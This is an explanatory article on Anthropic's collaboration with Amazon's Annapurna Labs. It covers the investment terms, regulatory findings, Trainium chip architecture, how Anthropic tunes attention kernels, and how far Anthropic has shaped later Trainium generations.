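# Anthropic and Annapurna Labs: the joint work on Trainium chips and kernels

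## Who agreed to what, and the chip it concerns

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, works with Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip design group, on a family of AI chips called Trainium. Anthropic's engineers write low-level programs for the chips, contribute to the software that Amazon supplies with them and advise on the design of later generations. The companies announced the arrangement on 22 November 2024, together with a further $4 billion Amazon investment in Anthropic, though parts of the arrangement are older.

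### Annapurna Labs and its accelerator

Three veterans of the chipmakers Intel and Broadcom founded Annapurna in 2011, and Amazon bought the Israeli start-up in 2015 for $350 million. Goldman (2025) reports in *Inside Amazon’s stealthy chip lab powering its $8 billion AI bet* that Annapurna first built chips for storage and network traffic in the data centres of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the Amazon business that rents computers to other companies. It released a general-purpose processor, Graviton, in 2018. It then made two accelerators, chips built to do the arithmetic of AI models: Inferentia in 2019, for running finished models, and Trainium, mainly for training new ones. Goldman dates Trainium to 2020, but Amazon wrote in October 2023 that it had launched the chip the year before. The dates probably differ because Goldman counts from when Amazon unveiled the chip and Amazon from when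 it began renting it out.

Amazon designs its own accelerator largely to reduce its dependence on Nvidia, which dominates the market. Nvidia's accelerators, called GPUs, cost up to $40,000 each by Goldman's figure, so a data centre with 20,000 of them may hold $800 million worth of another company's chips. Patel (2023), in *Amazon Anthropic*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, reported that Amazon was also getting far fewer Nvidia chips than its share of the cloud market would suggest. Its own chip gives Amazon more control over cost and supply, and a cheaper option to offer customers. Amazon advertised savings of up to 50% on the cost of training a model with Trainium, though this is the seller's best case. Patel thought the chip was poorly suited to large language models at the time, and if that was right, a customer able to find and fix its weaknesses was very useful to Amazon.

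The November 2024 agreement came as Amazon was bringing out the second generation, Trainium2. Peter DeSantis, then a senior vice president at AWS, explained the chip's design on stage in December 2024, in a talk transcribed in Ernest Chiang's *Think in Context*. Each Trainium2 package holds two compute chips side by side, next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and sixteen packages make up a server with 1.5 terabytes of that memory. The arithmetic units form a systolic array, in which each unit passes its result directly to its neighbour instead of writing it to memory and reading it back for the next step, as an ordinary processor would. This suits matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a language model's computation. Recent GPUs also contain dedicated matrix units, so the design differs from them less sharply than DeSantis suggested. Amazon reported in February 2026 that Trainium3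 was running production work and that it expected to start delivering Trainium4 in 2027.

### What the chip has to do

Training a language model means adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it is good at predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) across trillions of tokens of text. Running the trained model is called inference, and it has two phases that place nearly opposite demands on a chip.

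In the first phase, prefill, the model reads the prompt. All the prompt's tokens are available from the start, so the chip can process them together, and the limit is usually how fast it can calculate. In the second phase, decode, the model produces its answer one token at a time, each depending on the ones before it. For every new token, the chip has to read the entire model from memory but does little arithmetic with it.

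Decode performs far fewer operations per byte read from memory than prefill does. In a model with 100 billion weights stored in a 16-bit format, each weight takes two bytes, so generating one token requires reading 200 gigabytes and performing about 200 billion operations, a multiplication and an addition for each weight. That is roughly one operation per byte. During prefill, a single pass over the weights can process a prompt of 1,000 tokens, which gives about 1,000 operations per byte. Modern accelerators can perform hundreds of operations in the time they take to fetch one byte from HBM, so most of the arithmetic units are idle during decode. Engineers call such work memory-bound. Operators can reduce the problem by answering many users at once, since one reading of the weights then serves all of them, but the chip still has to read each conversation's stored context separately.

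DeSantis said decoding speed had begun to matter more because programs such as AI agents wait for the whole answer before taking their next step, so slow decoding delays the entire task. A chatbot only has to produce words faster than a person can read them.

Developers write their models in a general programming language, and a compiler translates that code into instructions for the particular chip. Because the compiler follows general rules, its instructions for some operations leave parts of the chip idle. A programmer who knows the hardware can instead write a kernel by hand. A kernel is a small program that carries out one of the model's operations directly on the accelerator. One such operation is attention, in which the model relates each token to earlier ones. An operation may run billions of times in the life of a model, so even a slightly faster kernel is worthwhile.

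### From a weekend test to the first investment

Anthropic and Annapurna were in contact before any money changed hands. Gadi Hutt, Annapurna's director of product and customer engineering, told the news site Semafor that Annapurna let Anthropic's researchers try a first-generation Trainium chip over a weekend, not long after Anthropic's founding in 2021. That weekend, an Anthropic employee found a flaw in the chip's compiler that was hurting performance. Hutt said this convinced Annapurna that it wanted to work with the team, but that "it took some time on the business side."

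Hutt gave Goldman a slightly different version, in which the relationship began in 2022. Annapurna would normally ask a customer what it planned to build, but Anthropic's training performance team told it to just hand over the chip, and came back with a full report of its tests. Tom Brown, Anthropic's co-founder and chief compute officer, recalled getting access on a Friday, trying to run a few small neural networks, and finding that some basic functions did not work correctly. Brown wrote up the problems, and Annapurna fixed them over successive rounds. The accounts are consistent if the test took place in 2022, which would also match Amazon's date for the launch of Trainium. All of them come from the two companies, years later, and neither company has published the test report. But they agree that Anthropic was debugging Trainium's software before Amazon became an investor.

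On 25 September 2023, Amazon announced that it would invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic for a minority stake, and that Anthropic would build, train and deploy its future models on Trainium and Inferentia. The two companies would also collaborate on future versions of both chips. Joint chip development was therefore part of the deal fourteen months before the announcement that made it well known. Anthropic described the chip commitment more cautiously in *Expanding access to safer AI with Amazon* (2023), writing that it would use Amazon's chips "in addition to existing solutions."

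The fullest public account of the 2023 terms is *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), in which the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided whether the deal counted as a merger it could investigate. Amazon paid $1.25 billion in September 2023 and $2.75 billion in March 2024 through convertible notes, which are loans that could turn into non-voting shares. It supplied computing power, including its own chips, on a non-exclusive basis. Amazon also gained the right to consult with and advise Anthropic's management on significant business issues. The CMA dropped the matter because Anthropic's UK turnover was below £70 million and the companies' combined share of supply gave it no other basis to act, so it did not need to decide whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic.

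At Amazon's re:Invent conference in December 2024, Brown said that the two companies' performance engineers had been working closely together for over a year. Sustained engineering work thus seems to have begun in late 2023, around the time of the first investment, and the weekend test seems to have been an isolated earlier effort.

### The announcement of 22 November 2024

Anthropic gave the more technical account of the new agreement. Its terms were as follows:

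- Amazon invests another $4 billion, for a total of $8 billion.
- Amazon remains a minority investor.
- AWS, already Anthropic's primary cloud provider, also becomes its primary training partner.
- Anthropic writes low-level kernels that run directly on Trainium.
- Anthropic contributes to Neuron, Amazon's software for Trainium, which comprises the compiler, runtime, libraries and profiler.
- Anthropic's engineers work with Annapurna's chip design team, both to get the most out of the hardware and to develop and optimise future generations of it.

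This adds kernels and Neuron to the 2023 text, which mentioned only collaboration on future chips. Anthropic described the engineering in the present tense, as work already under way, but presented training its most advanced models on Trainium as a plan. Amazon was firmer about the training, stating that Anthropic "will use" Trainium and Inferentia to train and deploy its future models.

Amazon's investment is the best documented part of the agreement. According to Amazon's *Form 10-Q* (2025), a quarterly filing with the US securities regulator, Amazon paid $1.3 billion of the new $4 billion in the last quarter of 2024 and was to pay the rest by the end of 2025, again for a convertible note. Some of its notes became non-voting preferred stock in early 2025, and it valued its whole holding at about $13.8 billion at the end of that March. The filing also mentions a commercial arrangement for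 cloud services that "includes the use of AWS chips," but gives no figure for it. In April 2026, Amazon agreed to invest $5 billion more.

In their two announcements, the companies left out most of the details needed to judge the engineering side. They did not state how many engineers are involved, where they work, who owns the resulting designs and kernels, how many chips Anthropic has to use, or whether the agreement is exclusive. The word "primary" implies that Anthropic may use other suppliers, and the CMA found the 2023 arrangement non-exclusive, but it made that decision two months before the new agreement.

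*Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report by the US Federal Trade Commission, adds only a little detail about this work, although the agency has the power to demand internal documents. It covers Amazon's partnership with Anthropic, Google's with Anthropic, and Microsoft's with OpenAI. In at least one of the three, employees could join the partner's teams and spend most of their working time there. The staff anonymised most such findings to protect trade secrets, so it is unclear whether Annapurna and Anthropic exchange engineers in this way.

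### Whether the investment bought the chip commitment

Two people familiar with the matter told Semafor that Anthropic's agreement to use Amazon's chips was separate from Amazon's decision to invest. Anthropic had its own reasons to want Trainium. Nvidia's chips were scarce, and Brown said a key benefit was Amazon's willingness to open up the chip's instruction set, the list of basic commands it can execute.

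On 7 November 2024, fifteen days before the deal was announced, The Information's *Amazon Discussing New Multibillion-Dollar Investment in Anthropic* cited one person involved in the negotiations. According to that person, Amazon was asking Anthropic to use a large number of servers with Amazon's own chips, but Anthropic preferred servers with Nvidia's. PYMNTS's *Report Says Amazon May Be Negotiating New Anthropic Investment* added, from the same article, that the size of the investment could depend on how many Amazon chips Anthropic agreed to use. DeepLearning.AI is the education company of Andrew Ng, who sits on Amazon's board. After the deal, it wrote in *AI Power Couple Recommits* that Anthropic would train and run its models on Amazon's chips "in exchange" for the money.

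A single anonymous source is thin evidence, but this one described both parts of the agreement before it was made. The report also helps explain why Amazon needed a second promise. Anthropic had already promised in 2023 to train future models on Trainium, but Semafor reported that it had trained its earlier Claude models on Nvidia's GPUs and Google's accelerators.

The FTC staff found a similar pattern in the companies' internal documents. At least one cloud provider had claimed publicly that its investment and its partner's spending commitment were separate and decided by different teams. But the documents suggested that several of the companies may have seen the two as linked, and one provider listed the chance of a large cloud commitment as its first reason for the partnership. At least one also saw its partnership as a way to keep a major AI developer from training only on a competitor's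 chips. That could describe either Amazon or Google, since both design accelerators and have invested in Anthropic. The companies had handed over their documents by September 2024, too early to cover the November deal.

"Separate" may only mean that separate teams signed separate contracts, which could still have come from one negotiation in which each side knew what the other wanted. On this evidence, Amazon probably used the investment to get a larger commitment to Trainium. Whether any contract made the money conditional on that commitment is not public. Some of the money flows back to Amazon either way. According to press reports cited by the FTC staff, Anthropic committed under the 2023 deal to spend $4 billion over five years, the same as Amazon's maximum investment at the time.

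The staff also warned that such partnerships can make it costly for a developer to leave, because Neuron works only with Amazon's chips and Amazon offers those chips only through its own cloud. Ferguson and fellow commissioner Melissa Holyoak voted to publish the report, but *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) objected to the chapter containing this warning as speculation and advised readers to skip it. The objection is fair for the effects on competition, which the staff had not studied. The technical point is harder to dispute, since a kernel written in Trainium's own instructions won't run on a GPU. Anthropic is less exposed than most customers would be, because it already writes for more than one kind of chip, at what Brown called "a huge cost."

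## How Anthropic writes and tunes kernels for Trainium

Most of what is public about Anthropic's kernel work comes from two talks to engineers at Amazon's re:Invent conference. Brown described the general approach in December 2024, and a year later Jonathan Gray, who leads Anthropic's inference work on Trainium, went through the tuning of a single kernel.

### Inside a NeuronCore

A Trainium2 chip has eight processing cores, which Amazon calls NeuronCores. Each contains four engines that can calculate at the same time:

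- The tensor engine multiplies matrices. It is a grid of 128 by 128 small units, each of which does a multiplication and an addition in every clock cycle.
- The vector engine handles operations in which each result depends on many inputs, such as adding up a row of numbers.
- The scalar engine applies a function to each number separately, such as the exponential that attention needs.
- The general-purpose engine, GpSimd, consists of eight small processors that run ordinary C or C++ code, for whatever doesn't suit the other engines.

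According to AWS's *Trainium2 Architecture Guide for NKI*, the tensor engine runs at 2.4 billion cycles per second. Its 16,384 units each do two operations per cycle, for a total of about 79 trillion operations per second in BF16, a 16-bit number format. The vector engine does about 1 trillion, so even a small amount of work outside the tensor engine can take up much of the running time.

The engines work on data in two banks of SRAM, the small, fast memory beside them. SBUF (28 megabytes per core) holds inputs and results, and PSUM (2 megabytes) collects the tensor engine's output. The chip's HBM is about 400 times as large as all this SRAM combined, so a model's weights have to stream through SRAM in pieces. Separate DMA engines copy data between HBM and SBUF while the other engines calculate. But one of the calculating engines has to execute the instructions that move results from PSUM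 to SBUF.

AWS's *NeuronCore-v3 Architecture* describes the NeuronCore's fast memory, its SRAM, as "software-managed". The compiler or the programmer therefore has to plan every transfer, whereas in an ordinary processor the hardware controls what stays in fast memory.

Kazuya's *AWS re:Invent 2025*, on the programmers' site DEV Community, contains two machine-made transcripts of Gray's session. The transcripts have errors, and one has Trainium3 where the speaker clearly meant Trainium4, but they agree on all of Gray's figures. Gray said that a kernel engineer's goal is to "make sure the Tensor Engine is always doing matrix multiplications." Everything else in a kernel is there to have the data for the next multiplication ready by the time the current one ends.

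No kernel can achieve Gray's goal when the work is memory-bound. Trainium2 reads about 3 terabytes per second from HBM and can perform about 630 trillion BF16 operations per second, or roughly 210 operations per byte read. Decoding for a single user needs only about one operation per byte. The goal makes sense for prefill, or for decoding with many users at once.

### Why Anthropic goes below the compiler

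Most developers leave all this planning to the compiler, which does it well but not perfectly. In *AWS re:Invent 2024 Monday Night Live Keynote With Peter Desantis*, Ernest Chiang's transcript of the earlier talk, Brown compared the task to Tetris, saying that the more tightly engineers pack the work, the faster and cheaper the model runs. He said that a single optimisation could free enough computing power to serve a million new customers, but didn't show how he calculated that number.

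Some outside evidence shows how much of the chip's speed the compiler leaves unused. In *AccelOpt*, a paper from Stanford, AWS and the University of Toronto, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) collected 14 kernels, most of them generated by Amazon's compiler, for operations found in real language models. For each kernel, they calculated the shortest possible running time, which is the longest of the times needed to move the data, do the matrix multiplications and do the remaining arithmetic. On Trainium2, the kernels averaged 45% of the speed this would allow. The limit assumes that all three kinds of work overlap perfectly, so 100% isn't a realistic expectation, but the gap is large.

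Anthropic's engineers write kernels in the Neuron Kernel Interface (NKI), a language embedded in Python. Ron Diamant, Trainium's chief architect, explained that programmers can use it at two levels. They can write operations on tiles, which are blocks of a matrix small enough for an engine to process in one instruction, much as they would in NumPy, Python's standard library for arrays. Where speed matters most, they can issue individual hardware instructions in the same program and set the order in which they run and where each tile is stored in SRAM.

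A single BF16 instruction multiplies a 128-by-128 tile by a 128-by-512 tile. To multiply two large matrices, a kernel loads tiles from HBM into SBUF, multiplies them on the tensor engine, adds up the partial results in PSUM and writes the sums back. Its performance depends mostly on the choice of tiles and how much these stages overlap.

Gopinath (2026), in *Amazon at MLSys*, described a contest in which teams wrote NKI kernels for an open model, Qwen3 30B-A3B. The best teams cut the model's response time by about 75%, though Gopinath did not say how well tuned the starting version was. NKI left beta only in April 2026, when AWS (2026) added the source code of its functions and a simulator that runs kernels on an ordinary processor. Brown had talked about writing Trainium kernels in NKI sixteen months earlier.

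### The instruction set and the profiler

Programming at this level requires knowing what instructions the chip has. Brown told Semafor that Anthropic had hired engineers who could reverse-engineer the instruction set of Nvidia's GPUs, and that this was "really annoying" because Nvidia tries to hide it. Anthropic did not have to do this for Trainium2 because Amazon was open about the chip.

Anyone can now use much, but not all, of the instruction set through NKI. AWS's *Trainium3 Architecture Guide for NKI* describes several hardware features that NKI programmers cannot yet call, including a more flexible instruction for the scalar engine. Neither company has said whether Anthropic can use such features before other customers.

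Engineers also need to know what the chip did. Brown said that Trainium was the first chip Brown had seen that could log the timing of every instruction, and that on other AI chips there is no way to know which instructions are running, which is like playing Tetris blindfolded. This overstates the difference, because Nvidia's profiler, Nsight Compute, shows a kernel's machine instructions and samples where they stall, though these samples are less informative than a complete, timed record.

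Trainium's profiler produces such a record down to the nanosecond, and Diamant said it does so without slowing the program. Gray showed the entry for one 128-by-128 multiplication, including the bytes of memory it read and wrote. When the tensor engine is idle, the cause is usually elsewhere, perhaps a late transfer or an overloaded vector engine. The trace shows what the tensor engine was waiting for, while an average utilisation figure shows only that time is being wasted.

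One early result was a faster version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, which Amazon offered on Trainium2 in December 2024. It ran up to 60% faster than the standard version, depending on the request. Brown credited both the hardware and the kernels. Neither company said what chips the standard version used or how many users shared each one, so it is impossible to tell how much of the speedup came from the kernels.

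### Tuning one attention kernel

A year later, Gray gave a far more informative example, presenting a real kernel and real optimisations while keeping the design of the Claude models secret.

The kernel computes attention. For each token, the model produces three lists of numbers, called the query, key and value. It multiplies each query by the keys of other tokens to get scores, turns the scores into weights that add up to one (a step called softmax, which uses exponentials), and takes the weighted average of the values. Gray's kernel starts with a large matrix multiplication that produces the queries, keys and values, then performs the attention, and ends with another large multiplication that converts the result into the form the rest of the model uses. It uses flash attention, which processes the scores tile by tile to avoid writing the full table of scores to HBM.

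The trace showed that the opening multiplication already kept the tensor engine packed with work, so the only way to speed it up was to make each individual multiplication take less time. Anthropic switched from BF16 to FP8, an 8-bit format, and this part ran twice as fast. That is the full speedup the hardware allows, since each unit in the grid can do two FP8 multiplications per cycle instead of one.

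Using FP8 risks losing accuracy because it covers a much smaller range of numbers than BF16. A direct conversion turns large values into infinity and small ones into zero, which Diamant said can completely destroy a model. Engineers therefore scale the numbers first, but a single scale for a whole matrix fails if one value is, say, 100 times larger than the others, because scaling then shrinks the others to almost nothing. Gray didn't say how Anthropic handles the scaling on Trainium2, or whether the change affected the quality of the answers.

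In the attention step, the trace showed a different problem. Multiplication came in bursts, and in the gaps between them the vector engine was moving results from one memory bank to another in many small operations. Gray didn't name the banks, but they were almost certainly PSUM and SBUF, because a calculating engine has to make that transfer. Every instruction takes a fixed time to start, on top of the time it needs for the data, so Anthropic changed the tiling to move the same data with fewer, larger instructions. This made attention 13% faster.

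Gray did not say how much of the total time attention takes. If it were 40%, the new total would be 0.6 + 0.4 ÷ 1.13, or about 0.95 of the old one. By Gray's account, Anthropic was using nearly a million Trainium2 chips, so saving 5% of the time across all of them would be equivalent to adding tens of thousands of chips.

Anthropic next changed how the chips communicate. Large models don't fit on one chip, so several chips split the calculation and repeatedly exchange partial results. By default, a chip copies its result from SRAM to HBM and sends it to another chip's HBM, and that second chip copies it into its own SRAM. Anthropic used a hardware feature that sends the data directly from one chip's SRAM to the other's. This also freed the general-purpose engine, which had been writing instructions for the copies.

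Gray said that communication took less time and decoding had lower latency, but did not say by how much. Small savings in communication can add up during decoding because the model exchanges data many times for each token. For example, if a model has 100 layers and exchanges data twice in each, saving five microseconds per exchange would save a millisecond per token. That is a tenth of the time per token for a model that produces 100 tokens per second.

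### What the Trainium3 figure means

With these changes, the kernel kept the tensor engine busy about 60% of the time on Trainium2. Gray said the figure was over 90% on Trainium3. Gray also described FP8 multiplications as four times faster on Trainium3, which must mean four times as fast as BF16, since they are only about twice as fast as FP8 on Trainium2. AWS lists each tensor engine at 315 trillion FP8 operations per second on Trainium3 and 158 trillion on Trainium2.

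Gray did not convert utilisation into useful work, but multiplying it by the chip's peak speed gives a rough estimate. The peak FP8 speed of a whole chip is about 1.3 petaflops (thousand trillion operations per second) for Trainium2 and 2.52 for Trainium3. That gives 0.6 × 1.3 = 0.78 petaflops for Trainium2 and 0.9 × 2.52 = 2.27 for Trainium3, so a Trainium3 chip would do roughly 2.9 times as much useful work on this kernel.

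That estimate assumes that all the multiplications run in FP8, which Gray did not say. It also assumes that an active engine is fully used. Zhang and colleagues define utilisation as the share of time an engine is active, so a multiplication that fills only half of the grid still counts as activity.

The rise from 60% to 90% utilisation is surprising, because a faster tensor engine would normally spend more of its time idle, waiting for everything else. At 60% utilisation, a kernel that takes 100 microseconds on Trainium2 spends 60 on multiplication, and the tensor engine is idle for the other 40. On Trainium3 the multiplication would take about 31 microseconds, so the idle time would have to shrink to 3 or 4 for utilisation to reach 90%. Unless Anthropic did further tuning that Gray left out, the rest of the chip must have improved even more than the tensor engine, so the hardware probably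 accounts for much of the rise.

Anthropic also chose this example itself, for a talk at Amazon's conference the day after Amazon announced that Trainium3 was on sale. Gray gave no running times, did not say how busy the tensor engine had been before any tuning, and did not compare Trainium with GPUs or Google's TPU accelerators. Such comparisons matter to customers because a chip can have high utilisation and still be slow or expensive for what it does.

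Chen, Shan and Gao (2026) replayed real coding-agent sessions on several accelerators for *AWS Challenger*, a SemiAnalysis report published in November. Trainium3 delivered more performance per dollar of total cost of ownership (the full cost of buying and running the hardware) than every other chip except Nvidia's newest, Vera Rubin. It did less well on the time to produce the first token. Annapurna's staff helped validate the tests, which are good evidence about the chip. But the tests used the open-source program vLLM, so they are weak evidence about Anthropic's kernels.

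### The cost of several chip families

Anthropic also uses GPUs and TPUs, and has to repeat much of this work for each. Part of the "huge cost" Brown spoke of is people. Hume, a lead on the performance team, recalls in *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* that in November 2023 Anthropic had new TPU and GPU clusters and a large Trainium cluster on the way, but too few performance engineers. Hume designed a test in which applicants speed up code for a simulated accelerator that produces a trace of every instruction, as Trainium does. More than 1,000 people have taken it, and dozens of them now work at Anthropic, including some who got the Trainium cluster running.

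Kernels written for one chip family don't transfer well to another because the chips organise work differently. A GPU programmer divides a task among thousands of threads, while Trainium's basic unit is the tile. Even moving from Trainium2 to Trainium3 takes some rewriting. Trainium3 reaches its top FP8 speed only with a format in which every 32 numbers share a scale, and the numbers must be arranged differently in SRAM. By AWS's figures, FP8 without shared scales runs no faster than BF16 on Trainium3. An unchanged FP8 kernel would therefore lose the doubled speed that Gray demonstrated on Trainium2.

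### AI systems that write Trainium kernels

Language models can now do some of this work if they have the tools. *NKI-Agent* (Tang, Huan and colleagues, 2026), a study by AWS researchers, tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 150 NKI programming tasks. With one attempt at each task and no tools, the model wrote a correct kernel for 6% of them. When it could compile its code, run it on a first-generation Trainium chip and revise it up to ten times, it succeeded on 77%. Models' training data contains little NKI code, and in one illustrative run the agent began by calling a function that doesn't exist. The compiler's error messages made up for much of this lack of training data. The study measured only whether the kernels were correct, not how fast they ran.

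Zhang and colleagues built AccelOpt to make their 14 kernels faster. It keeps six candidate versions of a kernel. One language model reads the profiler's output and proposes twelve plans for each candidate, and another implements each plan in two ways. The system runs all 144 resulting kernels on Trainium and keeps the best. A third model records which changes helped, for use in later rounds. In one case, the profile showed that a kernel was using less than 8% of the chip's arithmetic capacity. The planning model found that the code was rearranging the same block of data sixteen times, so the system rewrote it to do this once.

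After sixteen rounds, AccelOpt had raised average kernel performance from 45% to 59% of the theoretical limit on Trainium2, and from 49% to 61% on the first Trainium. With open models, the full set cost about $223 in model fees, while repeatedly asking Claude Sonnet 4 cost $5,807 for similar gains. On one kernel, AccelOpt reached 54.6% of the limit, slightly above the 52.7% reached by the best of three human-written versions. Those versions came from Amazon's tutorial, though, and specialists like Gray's team might have done better. AccelOpt also works only on single cores, so it could not have found the improvement in communication between chips.

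Anthropic's own engineers already work alongside such models. On Hume's test, Claude Opus 4.5 matched the best score any person had achieved in two hours. People with unlimited time could still clearly beat it, though Anthropic has since released stronger models. The test simulates a chip more like a TPU than Trainium, but it requires much the same skills. Hume writes that the team's work has shifted towards difficult debugging, system design, checking that systems are correct, and simplifying Claude's code.

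## How far Anthropic has shaped the chips and their software

A customer can influence a chip's circuits only until the designers finalise them, usually many months before the chip goes on sale. After that, the customer's advice can still change the software, the servers and the next generation of chips. A good first check on any claim about Anthropic's influence on a chip is therefore whether its advice came before the circuits were finalised.

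### Trainium2 came too early

Amazon announced Trainium2 at its re:Invent conference in November 2023 (Adrian, 2025, *Inside Amazon's AI Chip Architecture*). That was two months after the first investment and a year before the November 2024 agreement, so neither deal can have had much effect on the silicon. Anthropic's weekend test came earlier, but the only specific flaw the companies have described from it was in the compiler. According to the SemiAnalysis report *AWS Trainium3 Deep Dive* (Patel, Nishball and Chu, 2025), Marvell, the chip company that helped Amazon design Trainium2, took far too long over it, so the main design decisions were probably made even earlier.

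Anthropic had a more visible effect on how Amazon packaged the chip, though a big enough customer can have this effect just by placing an order. Amazon offers Trainium2 in servers of 16 linked chips and in UltraServers of 64. Patel and colleagues expected most of the chips to go into UltraServers, because Anthropic accounted for most of the demand and its models needed more chips working as one machine.

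### Trainium3 has the right features, but their origin is unclear

Trainium3 went on sale in December 2025, more than two years after the companies first promised to work together on future chips, so Anthropic's engineers could have influenced this one. Three of its new features address problems like those Gray described in Anthropic's kernels.

One is hardware for microscaling, which gives each small group of FP8 numbers its own scale, so an outlier reduces precision only within its own group. But finding the largest value in every group, scaling the numbers and later reversing the scaling takes a lot of extra computation. Trainium3 has dedicated circuits for this, which leaves the calculating engines free.

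Another is a faster softmax, the step in attention that turns scores into weights. Softmax has to run at higher precision than FP8, so it gains nothing from faster FP8 multiplication. Suppose a tile of attention needs 4 microseconds of multiplication and 4 of softmax, and the chip overlaps the two by working on several tiles at once. The tensor engine is then always busy. If FP8 cuts the multiplication to 1 microsecond, softmax still takes 4, and the tensor engine is idle three quarters of the time. Diamant said that Trainium3's new instructions run softmax four times faster with no loss of precision. In this example, softmax would then also take 1 microsecond, and the tensor engine would always be busy again.

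Amazon also changed how the chips connect. In a Trainium2 UltraServer, the 64 chips form a 4-by-4-by-4 grid whose edges wrap around, and each chip links directly only to its neighbours. A message crosses about three links on average and six at most. Trainium3 adds switches that connect every sled, a tray of four chips, to every other sled in a single hop. The switches matter most for mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few of their many sub-networks, called experts, for each token. Because the experts sit on different chips, the chips constantly have to send tokens to one another.

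The improvements in Trainium3 do match Anthropic's needs, but Gray described those needs only after the chip was finished. In the same session, Diamant gave a different origin for the improvements. In Kazuya's transcript, he says that "our software team posed a challenge to us," which was to build a chip whose sustained speed came as close as possible to its peak speed. Annapurna has many programmers who could have set that challenge. Amazon's *Take a look inside the lab where AWS makes custom chips* describes many of its employees as developers of the software that runs on the chips.

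The public evidence doesn't show that Anthropic proposed any of these features, though it may well have affected how Amazon ranked them. Anthropic contributes to Neuron, so its complaints could easily have reached the architects through the Neuron team. But the architects could have found these problems without Anthropic. They could calculate that softmax would fall behind if multiplication became four times faster. Microscaling follows an open industry standard, and Nvidia was already selling racks in which switches connected every chip to every other.

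### Trainium4 is the best candidate

Trainium4 is the first chip that Anthropic could have advised on from an early stage under the November 2024 agreement, because it is due almost three years after that date. Diamant said in December 2025 that Amazon was aiming for six times the FP8 computing speed, four times the memory bandwidth and twice the memory capacity of Trainium3, and would probably exceed these targets.

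A year later, AWS chief executive Matt Garman gave higher figures: ten times the computing speed, five times the bandwidth, twice the capacity and twice the power efficiency (Haranas, 2026, *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*). His tenfold figure is for FP4, a 4-bit format, so it may not be directly comparable with Diamant's sixfold one. Amazon expects Trainium4 UltraServers to enter production in the second half of 2027.

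*AWS年终技术演讲炸场！* (智东西, 2026), a Chinese report from the conference, attributes much of the increase in the targets to AI agents. Amazon had them run hundreds of power-use experiments in parallel. This cut months of circuit work to less than a week and made one important circuit 30% more energy-efficient.

Trainium4 will also have hardware for a compression method called trellis coding, which encodes numbers in groups instead of rounding each one separately. Diamant (2026), in *AWS Trainium4 delivers the full value of 4-bit AI*, says its precision is 98% of the theoretical limit. Any large developer that serves models would want this, because the chip reads fewer bytes for each token when the weights are smaller.

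Garman did not credit any customer in the remarks Haranas quotes. The evidence that Anthropic influenced Trainium4 is therefore mostly the timing and the companies' promise to develop future generations together. This makes some influence likely, but it doesn't show that Trainium4 would lack any particular feature without Anthropic.

### The claim that Anthropic is involved in every decision

SemiAnalysis has described a much larger role for Anthropic. Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and colleagues (September 2025) wrote in *Amazon’s AI Resurgence* that Anthropic was "heavily involved in all Trainium design decisions" and was in effect using Annapurna as a custom silicon partner. A company decides what its chip should do and pays such a partner to produce a design that a factory can make. The SemiAnalysis writers also believed that Anthropic had been heavily involved in the launch of the switched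 racks.

They argued that Trainium2 suited Anthropic's plans because it offered cheap memory bandwidth, even though Nvidia's chips were better in most respects. Anthropic was pushing reinforcement learning harder than any other AI developer, they wrote, and this work is limited more by memory bandwidth than by computing speed.

In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers, some process scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The writing stage, called the rollout, uses the same token-by-token decoding as a chatbot and is often memory-bound for the same reason.

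Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues compare Trainium2 with Nvidia's GB200. Trainium2 performs 667 trillion 16-bit operations per second and reads 2.9 terabytes per second from memory, or about 230 operations per byte. The GB200 performs 2,500 trillion and reads 8 terabytes, or about 312 per byte. A task that does fewer operations per byte than a chip's ratio is limited by memory speed and leaves part of the chip idle.

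Despite Trainium2's lower ratio, a GB200 is still 2.8 times as fast in purely memory-bound work, because it reads 2.8 times as many bytes per second. Trainium2 is the cheaper choice for such work if it costs less than about 36% as much to own and run. For work limited by arithmetic, the threshold is about 27%. At a cost between those two figures, Trainium2 would be the better buy for rollouts but not for ordinary training, which is roughly what SemiAnalysis concluded. But its cost estimates come from a proprietary model, so outsiders can't easily check them.

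Whether rollouts are memory-bound depends on how many answers the chip generates at once. With 16-bit weights, each additional answer adds about one operation per byte of weights read, so a batch of 230 would be enough to keep Trainium2's arithmetic units busy. A batch of that size is easy to reach when nobody is waiting for the answers. However, the chip has to read each answer's stored context separately, which takes longer as the answers grow.

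Mixture-of-experts models also need much bigger batches. *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026) reports that Ergo, a model Amazon released in December 2026, sends each token to 8 of 256 experts. Each expert therefore receives only one token in 32, and the batch would have to reach about 7,400 tokens before loading the experts' weights stopped limiting speed. Anthropic's designs are secret, but if Claude works in a similar way, the claim about rollouts is plausible. The step that adjusts the weights differs because the chip can process all the tokens together, as in prefill.

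Anthropic does use the chips this way. Chen and Patel (2026), in *Amazon’s Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King*, report that Anthropic runs production inference and rollouts on Trainium2 and Trainium3. This explains why Anthropic would buy Trainium, but it doesn't show that Anthropic shaped the design. Trainium2 was designed before the partnership, and Anthropic may have chosen it because it already suited the work.

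If Anthropic's need for bandwidth had shaped the later chips, their memory bandwidth should have grown faster than their arithmetic speed. The published figures allow a rough test. The last column estimates how many answers a chip can generate at once before arithmetic becomes the limit. The estimate ignores stored context, assumes a model that uses all its weights for every token, and accounts for smaller formats needing fewer bytes per weight.

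| Chip and format | Trillion operations per second | Terabytes per second | Operations per byte | Answers at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainium2, 16-bit | 667 | 2.9 | 230 | 230 |
| GB200, 16-bit | 2,500 | 8 | 312 | 312 |
| Trainium3, 16-bit | 667 | 4.9 | 136 | 136 |
| Trainium2, 8-bit | 1,300 | 2.9 | 448 | 224 |
| Trainium3, 8-bit | 2,520 | 4.9 | 514 | 257 |
| Trainium4, 4-bit (target) | 25,200 | 24.5 | 1,029 | 257 |

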